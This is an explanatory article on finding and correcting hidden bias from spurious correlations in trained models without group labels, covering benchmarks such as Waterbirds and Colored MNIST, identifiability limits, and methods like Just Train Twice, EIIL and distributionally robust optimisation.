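# Finding and removing hidden bias in trained models without group labels

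## What hidden bias is and how a model comes to carry it

A trained model has a hidden bias when its output depends systematically on a factor that the data don't label. For example, an image classifier might be trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If most of the waterbirds in its training photographs appear in front of water and most of the landbirds don't, the classifier can get most answers right by detecting only the water. An ordinary test will not expose this, because the test photographs usually come from the same source and contain the same pattern. The failure appears later, on photographs such as one of a duck in a wood. Research on hidden bias tries to identify the unlabeled factor and then stop the model from depending on it.

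An *attribute* is any property of an input, labelled or not, such as the background of a photograph, the gender of the person in it or the style of a text. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) represents an attribute as a function b(x) that equals 1 when the input x has the property and 0 when it does not. The paper calls an attribute *intrinsic* to a class if it defines membership, as shape does for a handwritten 7, and a *bias attribute* if it only tends to occur with the class. A *spurious correlation* is a correlation in the training data between a class and an attribute that does not define it.

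A *group* is the set of inputs that share a class and an attribute value. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land. A *group label* is an annotation that gives an input's group. The class label "waterbird" is not a group label because it doesn't specify the background.

"Bias" in this sense is a descriptive term, meaning that a model's decisions shift with some factor. A model that recognises ducks more easily on a lake is biased in this sense but wrongs nobody. The moral and legal sense, unfair treatment, needs a further premise. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from their online biographies. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women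 were only 11.6% of the surgeons it classified correctly. To call this result an injustice, the authors add a principle from political philosophy that people have a duty not to harm others through actions that draw on, and would compound, earlier injustices against them. Whether the principle applies depends on why so few surgeons are women, which cannot be determined by measuring the classifier.

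Formal fairness criteria still require such a judgement, because there are several to choose from. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) list demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups), equality of opportunity (equal chances for the qualified members of each group) and individual fairness (similar predictions for similar people), among others. They add that enforcing individual fairness can create gaps between subgroups.

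### Four test cases

Researchers test whether a method can detect hidden bias by using a dataset with a bias they already know about. They withhold the dataset's group labels from the method, then use them to score its results. Four datasets are used repeatedly for these tests.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, which leaves enough birds to measure accuracy on the groups that are rare in training.

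CelebA, which was not made for this purpose, contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, and each image has 40 yes-or-no annotations, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). The usual task is to decide whether the hair is blond, and the attribute under study is gender as annotated in the dataset. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the following sizes for the training groups of both datasets.

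| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

In Waterbirds, a water background predicts a waterbird and a land background predicts a landbird. In CelebA, by contrast, the gender imbalance is almost entirely in the blond class, where under 6% of people are men, compared with 48% of those who are not blond.

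*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, which is built from grey images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Each image is then coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of a second, and only 10% of the test set. Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below chance. This is arguably not a malfunction, because colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training data. Later versions vary the setup, and Vitry and colleagues use one with a 95% correlation.

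The main text case is Bias in Bios, a dataset named after the paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues that introduced it. They searched a public crawl of the web for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The model has to predict the occupation from the rest of the biography, with that first sentence removed. The researchers inferred gender from the pronouns, a binary scheme they describe as a simplification.

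Success on one of these datasets is weak evidence of success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published results and found that scores on Waterbirds and CelebA correlate only mildly. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds and CelebA also date from a time when classifiers were trained for a single task. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) argue that the two datasets no longer challenge multimodal language models, which answer questions about images without task-specific training. But these models still rely on spurious cues. On a set of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when a typical companion object was in view and 67.6% when it was not. These figures use the strongest cue found for each object, so the gap is nearer a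 worst case than an average. They found significant gaps in every model they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026.

### Why average accuracy hides the problem

In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 test images fit the spurious correlation, and the model classifies 98% of them (931) correctly. The other 50 contradict the correlation, and the model classifies only 46% of them (23) correctly. Its overall accuracy is 954 out of 1,000, or 95.4%, which looks good. If it got all 50 wrong, it would still score 93.1%.

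The usual remedy is to report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{inputs in group } g}$$

In the example, worst-group accuracy is 46% if the 50 exceptions are treated as one group. Sagawa and colleagues measured gaps of similar size in 2019. Their standard image models averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group, and 94.8% on CelebA but 41.1% in the worst group.

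Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Which group is worst can also change. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, reran audits on US census data with every label available, changing only the random seed (which also changed the rows sampled). The worst-off combination of race and sex differed in 58.4% of the comparisons. Worst-group accuracy also cannot be computed without group labels, which is a more basic problem for anyone looking for a hidden bias.

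### How training produces the bias

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so they barely affect this average early in training. Nothing in the formula marks the background as the wrong cue either, and that judgment requires assumptions from outside the data.

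Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show roughly what happens during training. After one pass through the data, their Waterbirds model had 93.8% average test accuracy but only 6.7% on the worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including those from rare groups, but still reached only 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group. It had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

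Why should the background win out early? Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work out an answer for linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of their inputs. Training such a classifier, with the usual penalty on large weights or by plain gradient descent on separable data, favours solutions with small weights. The authors rewrite the weights in coordinates where the data have equal spread in every direction. The size of the weights then becomes

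$$\sum_{k} \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where v_k is how much the classifier relies on direction k after the rescaling, and λ_k is the original variance of the data along it. Relying on a direction with variance 25 therefore costs one twenty-fifth as much as relying equally on a direction with variance 1. If a spurious attribute produces large variation in the data, as a background plausibly does, it is cheap to use. In the authors' simulations the classifier used the cheap spurious feature for most points and fitted the exceptions with random noise.

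They tested the account by rescaling the data to equal variance before fitting ("whitening"), which removes the advantage of higher-variance features. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 13.5 percentage points without group labels. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words are the spurious cue. They suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in their sense. The mechanism therefore seems real for some biases but may not hold for all of them.

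Bias can also enter through the class labels. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) examines training sets labelled by rough automatic rules instead of people. A credit-score threshold may work reasonably well for most loan applicants but poorly for immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history. On a standard census dataset, one automatic rule was 90 to 100% accurate for one group and 60 to 70% for the other. A model that accurately reproduces such labels also reproduces their errors, which count as correct on a test set labelled by the same rule.

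### Why deleting the sensitive column does not help much

An obvious precaution is to withhold the sensitive attribute from the model, which is known as fairness under unawareness. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from every biography. They then trained classifiers to guess gender from the remaining text, on data balanced by gender and occupation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier based only on which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%.

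The occupation classifiers could use those remnants as well. Deleting the explicit markers narrowed the gender gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but for some occupations the gap stayed very large. Words that gave gender away included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the network put more weight on "women" once the pronouns were gone. So many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. The paper compares this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal gender, so organisers roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

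With photographs there is no column to delete in the first place.

### The chest-drain case

The best-known real example comes from radiology. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed very often had no drain. He then labelled by hand which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains.

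The network's overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases. The network performed worse on the cases that matter more clinically, since patients with a drain have already been treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

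Later work has added to that result. Detectors of this kind also did worse on one sex than on the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that drains were unevenly distributed between men and women, and that the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant once the data were balanced for drains. Much of the apparent bias about sex, a recorded attribute, came from drains, which were unrecorded. Drain labels are still scarce. CheXpert, another large X-ray collection, has none, so to use it for *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) the researchers had to train a separate drain detector and discard every image it could not classify confidently. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in newer models, which can have good average scores but fail badly on particular findings.

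### What it means for a bias to be inside a model

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, until the last layer gives a score for every class. The list a layer produces for an input is the input's *activation* at that layer. The model f splits into two parts, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g computes the activation a = g(x) and h turns it into class scores. In ResNet-50, the image network used in many of these experiments, the activation just before the final scores has 2,048 numbers.

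Each activation a is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A *direction* is a vector w in that space, and an input's position along it is the weighted sum w·a. If w·a is high for photographs with water behind the bird and low for those with forest, regardless of the bird, then w is a direction for background. A direction usually combines many of the 2,048 numbers, so looking at them one at a time may not reveal it.

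A *probe* is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. The researcher collects activations for inputs whose attribute is known, leaves the network itself unchanged, and fits a formula such as

$$P(b = 1 \mid a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + c)$$

where c is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts the attribute well on new inputs, the layer encodes it, and the fitted w is a candidate direction. The same tool can predict the class instead of the attribute, which is how Holstege and colleagues use it.

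A model can encode an attribute without using it to make predictions. Suppose the final score for "waterbird" is u·a, where a is the activation and u is the last layer's list of weights. Moving the activation a distance t along a background direction w of length one changes the score by t(u·w). If u·w is zero, the layer still encodes the background, but a shift along w doesn't change the score. If u·w is large, the background strongly affects the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a related gap between using an attribute and causing harm. Their network gave weight to the word "women" even for occupations where it treated men and women about equally.

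A probe also needs examples with the attribute already labelled. It can check a suspicion, but somebody has to have the suspicion first.

### Why the labels are missing

The law sometimes limits the collection of group labels. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts collecting data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions or religious belief, and US rules that require lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, religion or sex. People also decline to answer, for privacy or because they expect the answer to count against them, as when they apply for a job in a field dominated by the other sex. Tomar adds that institutions' records are often inconsistent and that labels are missing more often for some groups than for others, so the remaining labels can be misleading.

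Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say it is time-consuming, and perhaps practically impossible, for an expert to list every clinically important subset in advance and label the test data for all of them. This approach also protects only against what the expert thinks to list, and a new treatment can put an unfamiliar object into the images at any time. ChestX-ray14, for example, came with labels for 14 conditions but none for chest drains, which are a treatment.

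Some factors go unrecorded because no one would think to record them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard medical audit, which breaks results down by recorded categories, misses performance drops caused by properties of the image signal itself, because clinical logs do not record those properties. In audits of this kind, the *audit set* (the held-out data used to look for bias in a finished model) typically has a diagnosis for each image and very little else.

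## Why data alone cannot reveal which factor is the bias

A radiologist knows that a chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung and not part of the disease. A training set of X-rays and diagnoses lacks that knowledge because it shows only how often drains, collapsed lungs and diagnoses occur together. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm can tell from such frequencies alone which factor is spurious, however large the training set.

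Their result concerns data from several *environments*, meaning sets of examples collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals or in different years. A valid feature directly causes the label, so its link with the label is the same in every environment, while a spurious feature's link can change. If the data include which environment each example came from, an algorithm can compare the environments and keep the features whose links stay the same. Most training sets pool examples from different sources without this information.

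### Two processes that produce the same data

Take a label and two features, A and B, each equal to 0 or 1. In the pooled training set, A agrees with the label 75% of the time and B agrees 85% of the time, in these proportions:

| Case | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| A and B both agree with the label | 0.6375 |
| Only A agrees | 0.1125 |
| Only B agrees | 0.2125 |
| Neither agrees | 0.0375 |

A model trained in the standard way will follow B whenever the two features disagree, since B is then right about 65% of the time (0.2125 out of 0.325). Whether that is a mistake depends on how the data arose, and Lin and colleagues give two possibilities.

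In one process, A is the valid feature. A coin flip sets A, and the label copies A 75% of the time in each of two equally large environments. B then copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, an average of 85%.

In the other process, B is the valid feature. A coin flip sets B, and the label copies B 85% of the time in both environments. Feature A copies the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, an average of 75%.

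Both processes produce exactly the table above. For instance, both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of cases under either process. These are exact probabilities, not estimates, so collecting more pooled data wouldn't help distinguish the two processes.

Now suppose the classifier is tested in a new environment where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. If the first process is the true one, a classifier that follows A will be right 75% of the time, and one that follows B will be right 10% of the time. If the second process is the true one, those figures become 10% for A and 85% for B. An algorithm given only the pooled data cannot choose differently in the two situations, so it must fail in one of them.

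The paper's Theorem 1 extends this beyond the example. For any pooled distribution that contains a spurious feature linked to the label, there is another process that yields the same distribution but in which a formerly spurious feature is valid. The proof swaps the roles of two features, using the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order:

$$P(a)\,P(y \mid a)\,P(b \mid a, y) \;=\; P(b)\,P(y \mid b)\,P(a \mid b, y)$$

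The left side can be read as a process in which a causes the label y, and the right side as one in which b does. One process may be far more plausible than the other, but judging that requires information beyond the data.

### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

Lin and colleagues tested this by training models on two datasets. Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape is the valid cue and its colour the spurious one, follows the first process. They also built a version with the roles swapped, which follows the second process. In that version, colour determines the label (with 15% noise), and the link between shape and label reverses in the test set. They compared standard training with three other methods. IRM, the method for which Colored MNIST was designed, is given the environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. EIIL infers the environments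 from the behaviour of an initial, biased model, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong.

| Method | Receives environments | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the valid cue only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

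EIIL matches IRM on Colored MNIST without needing the environments. But it also discards colour on the mirror-image dataset, where colour is the feature it should use. Training accuracy can't show which feature is the bias, because it is nearly identical on the two training sets. Standard training scored 86.4% and 86.3%, and LfF scored 76.7% and 76.6%.

A further experiment suggests that EIIL can fail when the valid feature predicts the label better than the spurious one. In simulated data, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. When the valid feature agreed 80% of the time, EIIL raised the lowest accuracy across four test environments from 25.8% to 49.2%. When the valid feature agreed 90% of the time, EIIL lowered it from 57.3% to 16.8%. The researchers attribute such failures to the first model,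 which may not rely on the spurious feature in the way EIIL requires.

### Attempts to get by with less

Some later papers looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, proved a similar impossibility for graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. They proposed two conditions. Every spurious link must vary between the training environments, and the same part, valid or spurious, must always be the better predictor. They write that the second condition resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*.

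The condition doesn't seem to be enough to identify the bias. In the first process above, the spurious feature is the stronger cue in both environments, and in the second process the valid one is. Both processes therefore meet the condition, yet they produce identical data. The proof that the method works also assumes that an assistant model can split the data into two sets in which the spurious parts have nothing in common within a class, which is close to assuming that the bias has already been found.

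The method performed well in tests. When a valid cue was right 70% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, it reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for standard training. But none of the four synthetic settings was the mirror image of another, so the experiment could not show the failure the theory predicts.

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Yong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, environments can be inferred from attributes that are independent of the label. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the conditions add information that the data alone do not contain.

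### When the environments are known

Recording the environments removes the ambiguity in the two-feature example, but it isn't always enough. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small simulated cases in which two different sets of features look stable across two environments, and a third environment is needed to eliminate one of them. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that stability identifies the true causes of a label only under two further assumptions. An incomplete set of causes can pass the test if one assumption fails, and consequences of the label can pass if the other does. For example, a chest drain is a consequence of a collapsed lung diagnosis, and if every hospital in a dataset inserted drains at the same rate, the drain would look as stable as the collapsed lung.

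Even when the data do determine the right answer, finding it can take too much computation. Checking one set of features is easy, because it only requires fitting a predictor in each environment and comparing the weights. But 20 features have more than a million subsets, and 100 features have about 10³⁰. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether any useful stable predictor exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relationships and exact statistics in place of samples. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists.

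Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reached a related conclusion about learning from samples. They start with a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few features among many, and assume that no fast algorithm can find that combination. They then add a spurious feature whose link with the label differs between environments. Exhaustive search can still find the stable combination from a manageable number of samples, but no fast algorithm can, because it would also solve the original problem.

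This result depends on a strong assumption. Well-known conjectures about finding hidden clusters in random graphs motivate the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues say that it does not follow from existing results about those conjectures. They also describe the hardness as worst-case, meaning that it applies to data constructed to be difficult, not to typical benchmarks. In a milder simulation, the best fast method succeeded with enough data, though it needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search.

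### Why varied environments matter more than many

In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues use a separation parameter, γ, to measure how different the environments are. For inputs with the same valid features, they compute the average value of each spurious feature in each environment. The gap between the highest and lowest averages shows how much that feature shifts. γ is the largest such gap over all the spurious features, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. If 95% of the waterbirds in each of two sets of photographs were on water, γ for the background would be zero. If only half the waterbirds in one set were on water, γ would be much larger.

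In their simplified model, where environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features, identical shifts make the valid features impossible to identify with any amount of data. With enough variation in the right directions, the total number of samples needed across all environments grows as

$$N \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{\gamma^2}$$

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and k the number that are valid. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. The number of environments does not appear in the formula, so splitting the same total among more of them gains nothing by itself.

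It can still matter, because γ is a single number and a large shift in one spurious feature may leave another almost unchanged. The paper's general guarantee that every spurious direction shows up requires at least d − k + 1 environments, though fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has a simple structure.

In simulations, the share of valid features that the method identified rose from 20% to 100% as γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6. Picking at random would also give 20% in the paper's default setup, which has 4 valid features among 20. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample size tenfold raised the share from 70% to 100%.

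The image benchmarks are weaker evidence. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" one. But the second setting also reduced the spurious correlation that the environments shared, and standard training, which ignores environments, improved more, from 68% to 84%. Much of IRM's gain probably came from less biased data rather than better use of the environments.

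Finding the stable features also does not settle whether to discard the rest. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels when 95% of the cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another. A predictor that ignores the grass is safer if cows may appear on sand, but it is less accurate wherever most cows still stand on grass.

### What discovery methods bring in from outside

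Any method that finds a hidden bias without group labels must therefore rely on something beyond the data. The most common choice is to assume that a model learns spurious cues earlier, or more strongly, than valid ones. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) calls this the "strong spurious assumption" and holds that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is the stronger one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) trains a first network meant to learn only the spurious features, on the grounds that these are learned first, and then pushes a second network towards the remaining features. The assumption has some support, since backgrounds and colours are often easy to learn. When it is false, the method removes the valid cue, as the mirror-image experiment shows.

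*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) tries to reduce the risk of a wrong guess by proposing candidate biases from several different representations of the same examples, then testing each one in the features of the model under study. It also assumes that those features contain enough valid information to perform the task once the bias is removed.

A few group labels can resolve the ambiguity for the attributes they cover, and some methods use a small audit set with such labels. Lin and colleagues point out that Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong, needs a small annotated set to tune its settings. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) treats having no attribute labels for training, model selection or tuning as a separate and harder problem.

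*ZIN* proposes using side information, such as the time or place at which each example was recorded. This information must meet two conditions: it must add no information about the label once the valid features are known, and it must allow some split of the data in which each spurious link changes. In one simulation, the spurious link varied from north to south but not from east to west. The method's lowest test accuracy was 77.2% with the north–south coordinate and 16.8% with only the east–west one. On a CelebA task of recognising smiles, with gender as the hidden spurious attribute, one extra annotation such as age left the lowest accuracy at 47.6%, the same as standard training, while seven raised it to 67.3%. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can check the two conditions from the data without making more assumptions.

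Another source is the knowledge in a language model, or in a vision-language model trained on images and text. Such a model can suggest that lakes and reeds often appear in photographs of waterbirds. It can also draw on text that treats a bird and its surroundings as different things, a distinction that a bird classifier's training set does not contain. This knowledge is probably most limited for factors that people seldom write about, such as the signal properties of an X-ray scanner.

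Edited inputs can also replace environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (2022) uses transformations that change only the non-causal part of an input, which avoids having to identify the causal features explicitly. Replacing the lake behind a duck with a forest is one such change, but choosing it requires knowing that the lake is not what makes the bird a duck. Without that knowledge, an edit shows only that the model depends on a factor. Recolouring a digit would change a colour-based classifier's predictions on both Colored MNIST and its mirror image, although the dependence on colour is a fault in only one of them.

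That leaves a person's judgement, which most of the other sources rely on at some point. That judgement can depend on what the model is for as well as on what causes what. For example, a chest drain is a spurious cue in a system meant to find untreated collapsed lungs, but it is the target in a system meant to list patients who already have a drain, even if both systems use the same X-rays.

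## Using a model's own mistakes in place of group labels

A bird classifier that has learned to detect water will make most of its errors on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Those errors can stand in for the missing group labels, and a second model can be trained with extra weight on the misclassified images. Several methods built on this idea appeared around 2020. They all rely on the assumption that models learn spurious cues first.

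Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Learning from Failure*. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% of the training images of each digit had the colour assigned to that digit, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour. On test images where digit and colour were unrelated, the digit network was right 50.3% of the time, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. The colour network was still right almost 100% of the time. The correlation reduced accuracy only when the spurious attribute was easier to learn than the intended one.

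The training curves differed too. When colour was the spurious attribute, the loss on images that fit the correlation soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it began to fall. For a while, the model's errors could therefore be used to identify the exceptions. When colour was the target, the two curves were almost indistinguishable, so errors would have been little help in finding the exceptions.

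### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, reduced the idea to four steps:

1. Train a first model in the standard way, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Run it on the training set and collect the examples it misclassifies. This is the error set E.
3. Copy each example in E so that it appears λ times in the training set.
4. Train a second model in the standard way on the enlarged set.

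The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives standard training. T matters because a network that trains for long enough fits every training image and leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues tried values of T from 20 to 100 and got good results only between about 40 and 60.

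They then used the withheld group labels to check which groups were in the error set. On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group where standard training does worst. These birds made up 19.1% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data.

However, most of the error set consisted of other examples. Waterbirds on water, for which the spurious correlation holds, were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data, so they made up about half of the error set. By the same calculation, blond women made up about three-quarters of the error set on CelebA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first model also errs on these groups because their classes are rare. So the errors pick out examples from rare classes as well as examples where the spurious correlation fails.

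Those extra examples were useful. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. But replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86%, so the mix of groups seems to matter much more than the specific images.

The paper compares the method with Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which uses a group label for every training example and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, the spurious cue is the presence of negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious cue is the mention of some demographic groups.

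| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed about 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. It also lowered average accuracy, from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence for the method, because balancing the toxic and non-toxic classes alone does about as well there as group DRO.

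### Other ways to use a biased model

Learning from Failure, the method that Nam and colleagues built on their experiments, trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to be as biased as possible. Its loss is

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example that the network already gets right with probability 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, and one at 0.01 keeps 10%. Easy examples dominate, and the network settles further into the shortcut.

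The second network trains on all the data, with each example weighted by

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x) + \ell_D(x)}$$

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on the example and ℓ_D is the second network's own. An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75. On the coloured digits, with 99.5% of training images fitting the correlation, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO reached 59.7% with the colour labels.

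Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, used a biased model to infer environments instead of weights. Their method, EIIL, starts from a trained reference model Φ and keeps it fixed. It gives each training example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e, and adjusts these probabilities to maximise

$$\sum_{e} \left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

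Here w multiplies the reference model's scores, and the gradient measures how much an environment's loss would change if those scores became slightly more or less confident. More confidence would lower the loss on examples where the shortcut works, and less confidence would lower it on examples where the shortcut fails. A random split mixes both kinds of example in each environment and their effects partly cancel, so maximising the gradient separates the two kinds. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the best split puts examples that fit the correlation in one environment and exceptions in the other.

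A method that needs environments can then train on the inferred ones. With group DRO as the second stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO with true group labels reached 84.6%.

EIIL can fail when the valid feature predicts the label better than the spurious one. Creager and colleagues traced this failure to the reference model by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. The reference model learned colour when more than 20% of labels were flipped, and EIIL worked. When less than 10% were flipped, the reference model learned shape, the valid feature, and EIIL failed. EIIL did well at every share of flipped labels when they used a hand-coded reference model that relied only on colour.

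*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) infers groups from a model's activations instead of its errors. Its method, GEORGE, trains a standard model, clusters the activations within each class, and uses the clusters as the groups in group DRO. If waterbirds on land produce different activations from waterbirds on water, they should form their own cluster even if the model classifies both correctly. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over standard training. On CelebA it fell well short of group DRO with true group labels, but clustering the activations of a separate pretrained network nearly closed the gap, which suggests that the biased model's activations did not separate the groups well.

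### Protecting the worst-off without identifying them

Fairness researchers arrived at a similar approach from a different starting point. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) considers a system whose users' demographic groups are not recorded. Its aim comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. For a classifier, that means lowering the loss of the worst-off group, whichever group that is.

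*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) does this by minimising the highest loss that any allowed reweighting of the training data can produce. In one standard version, called CVaR, the model minimises

$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{where } \sum_i q_i = 1 \text{ and } 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

With α = 0.2, no example can have more than five times its normal weight, so the maximum is the average loss over the worst 20% of the data. No group that makes up at least 20% of the data can have a higher average loss than this, even if nobody has thought of that group. The drawback is that the worst 20% may not resemble any real group.

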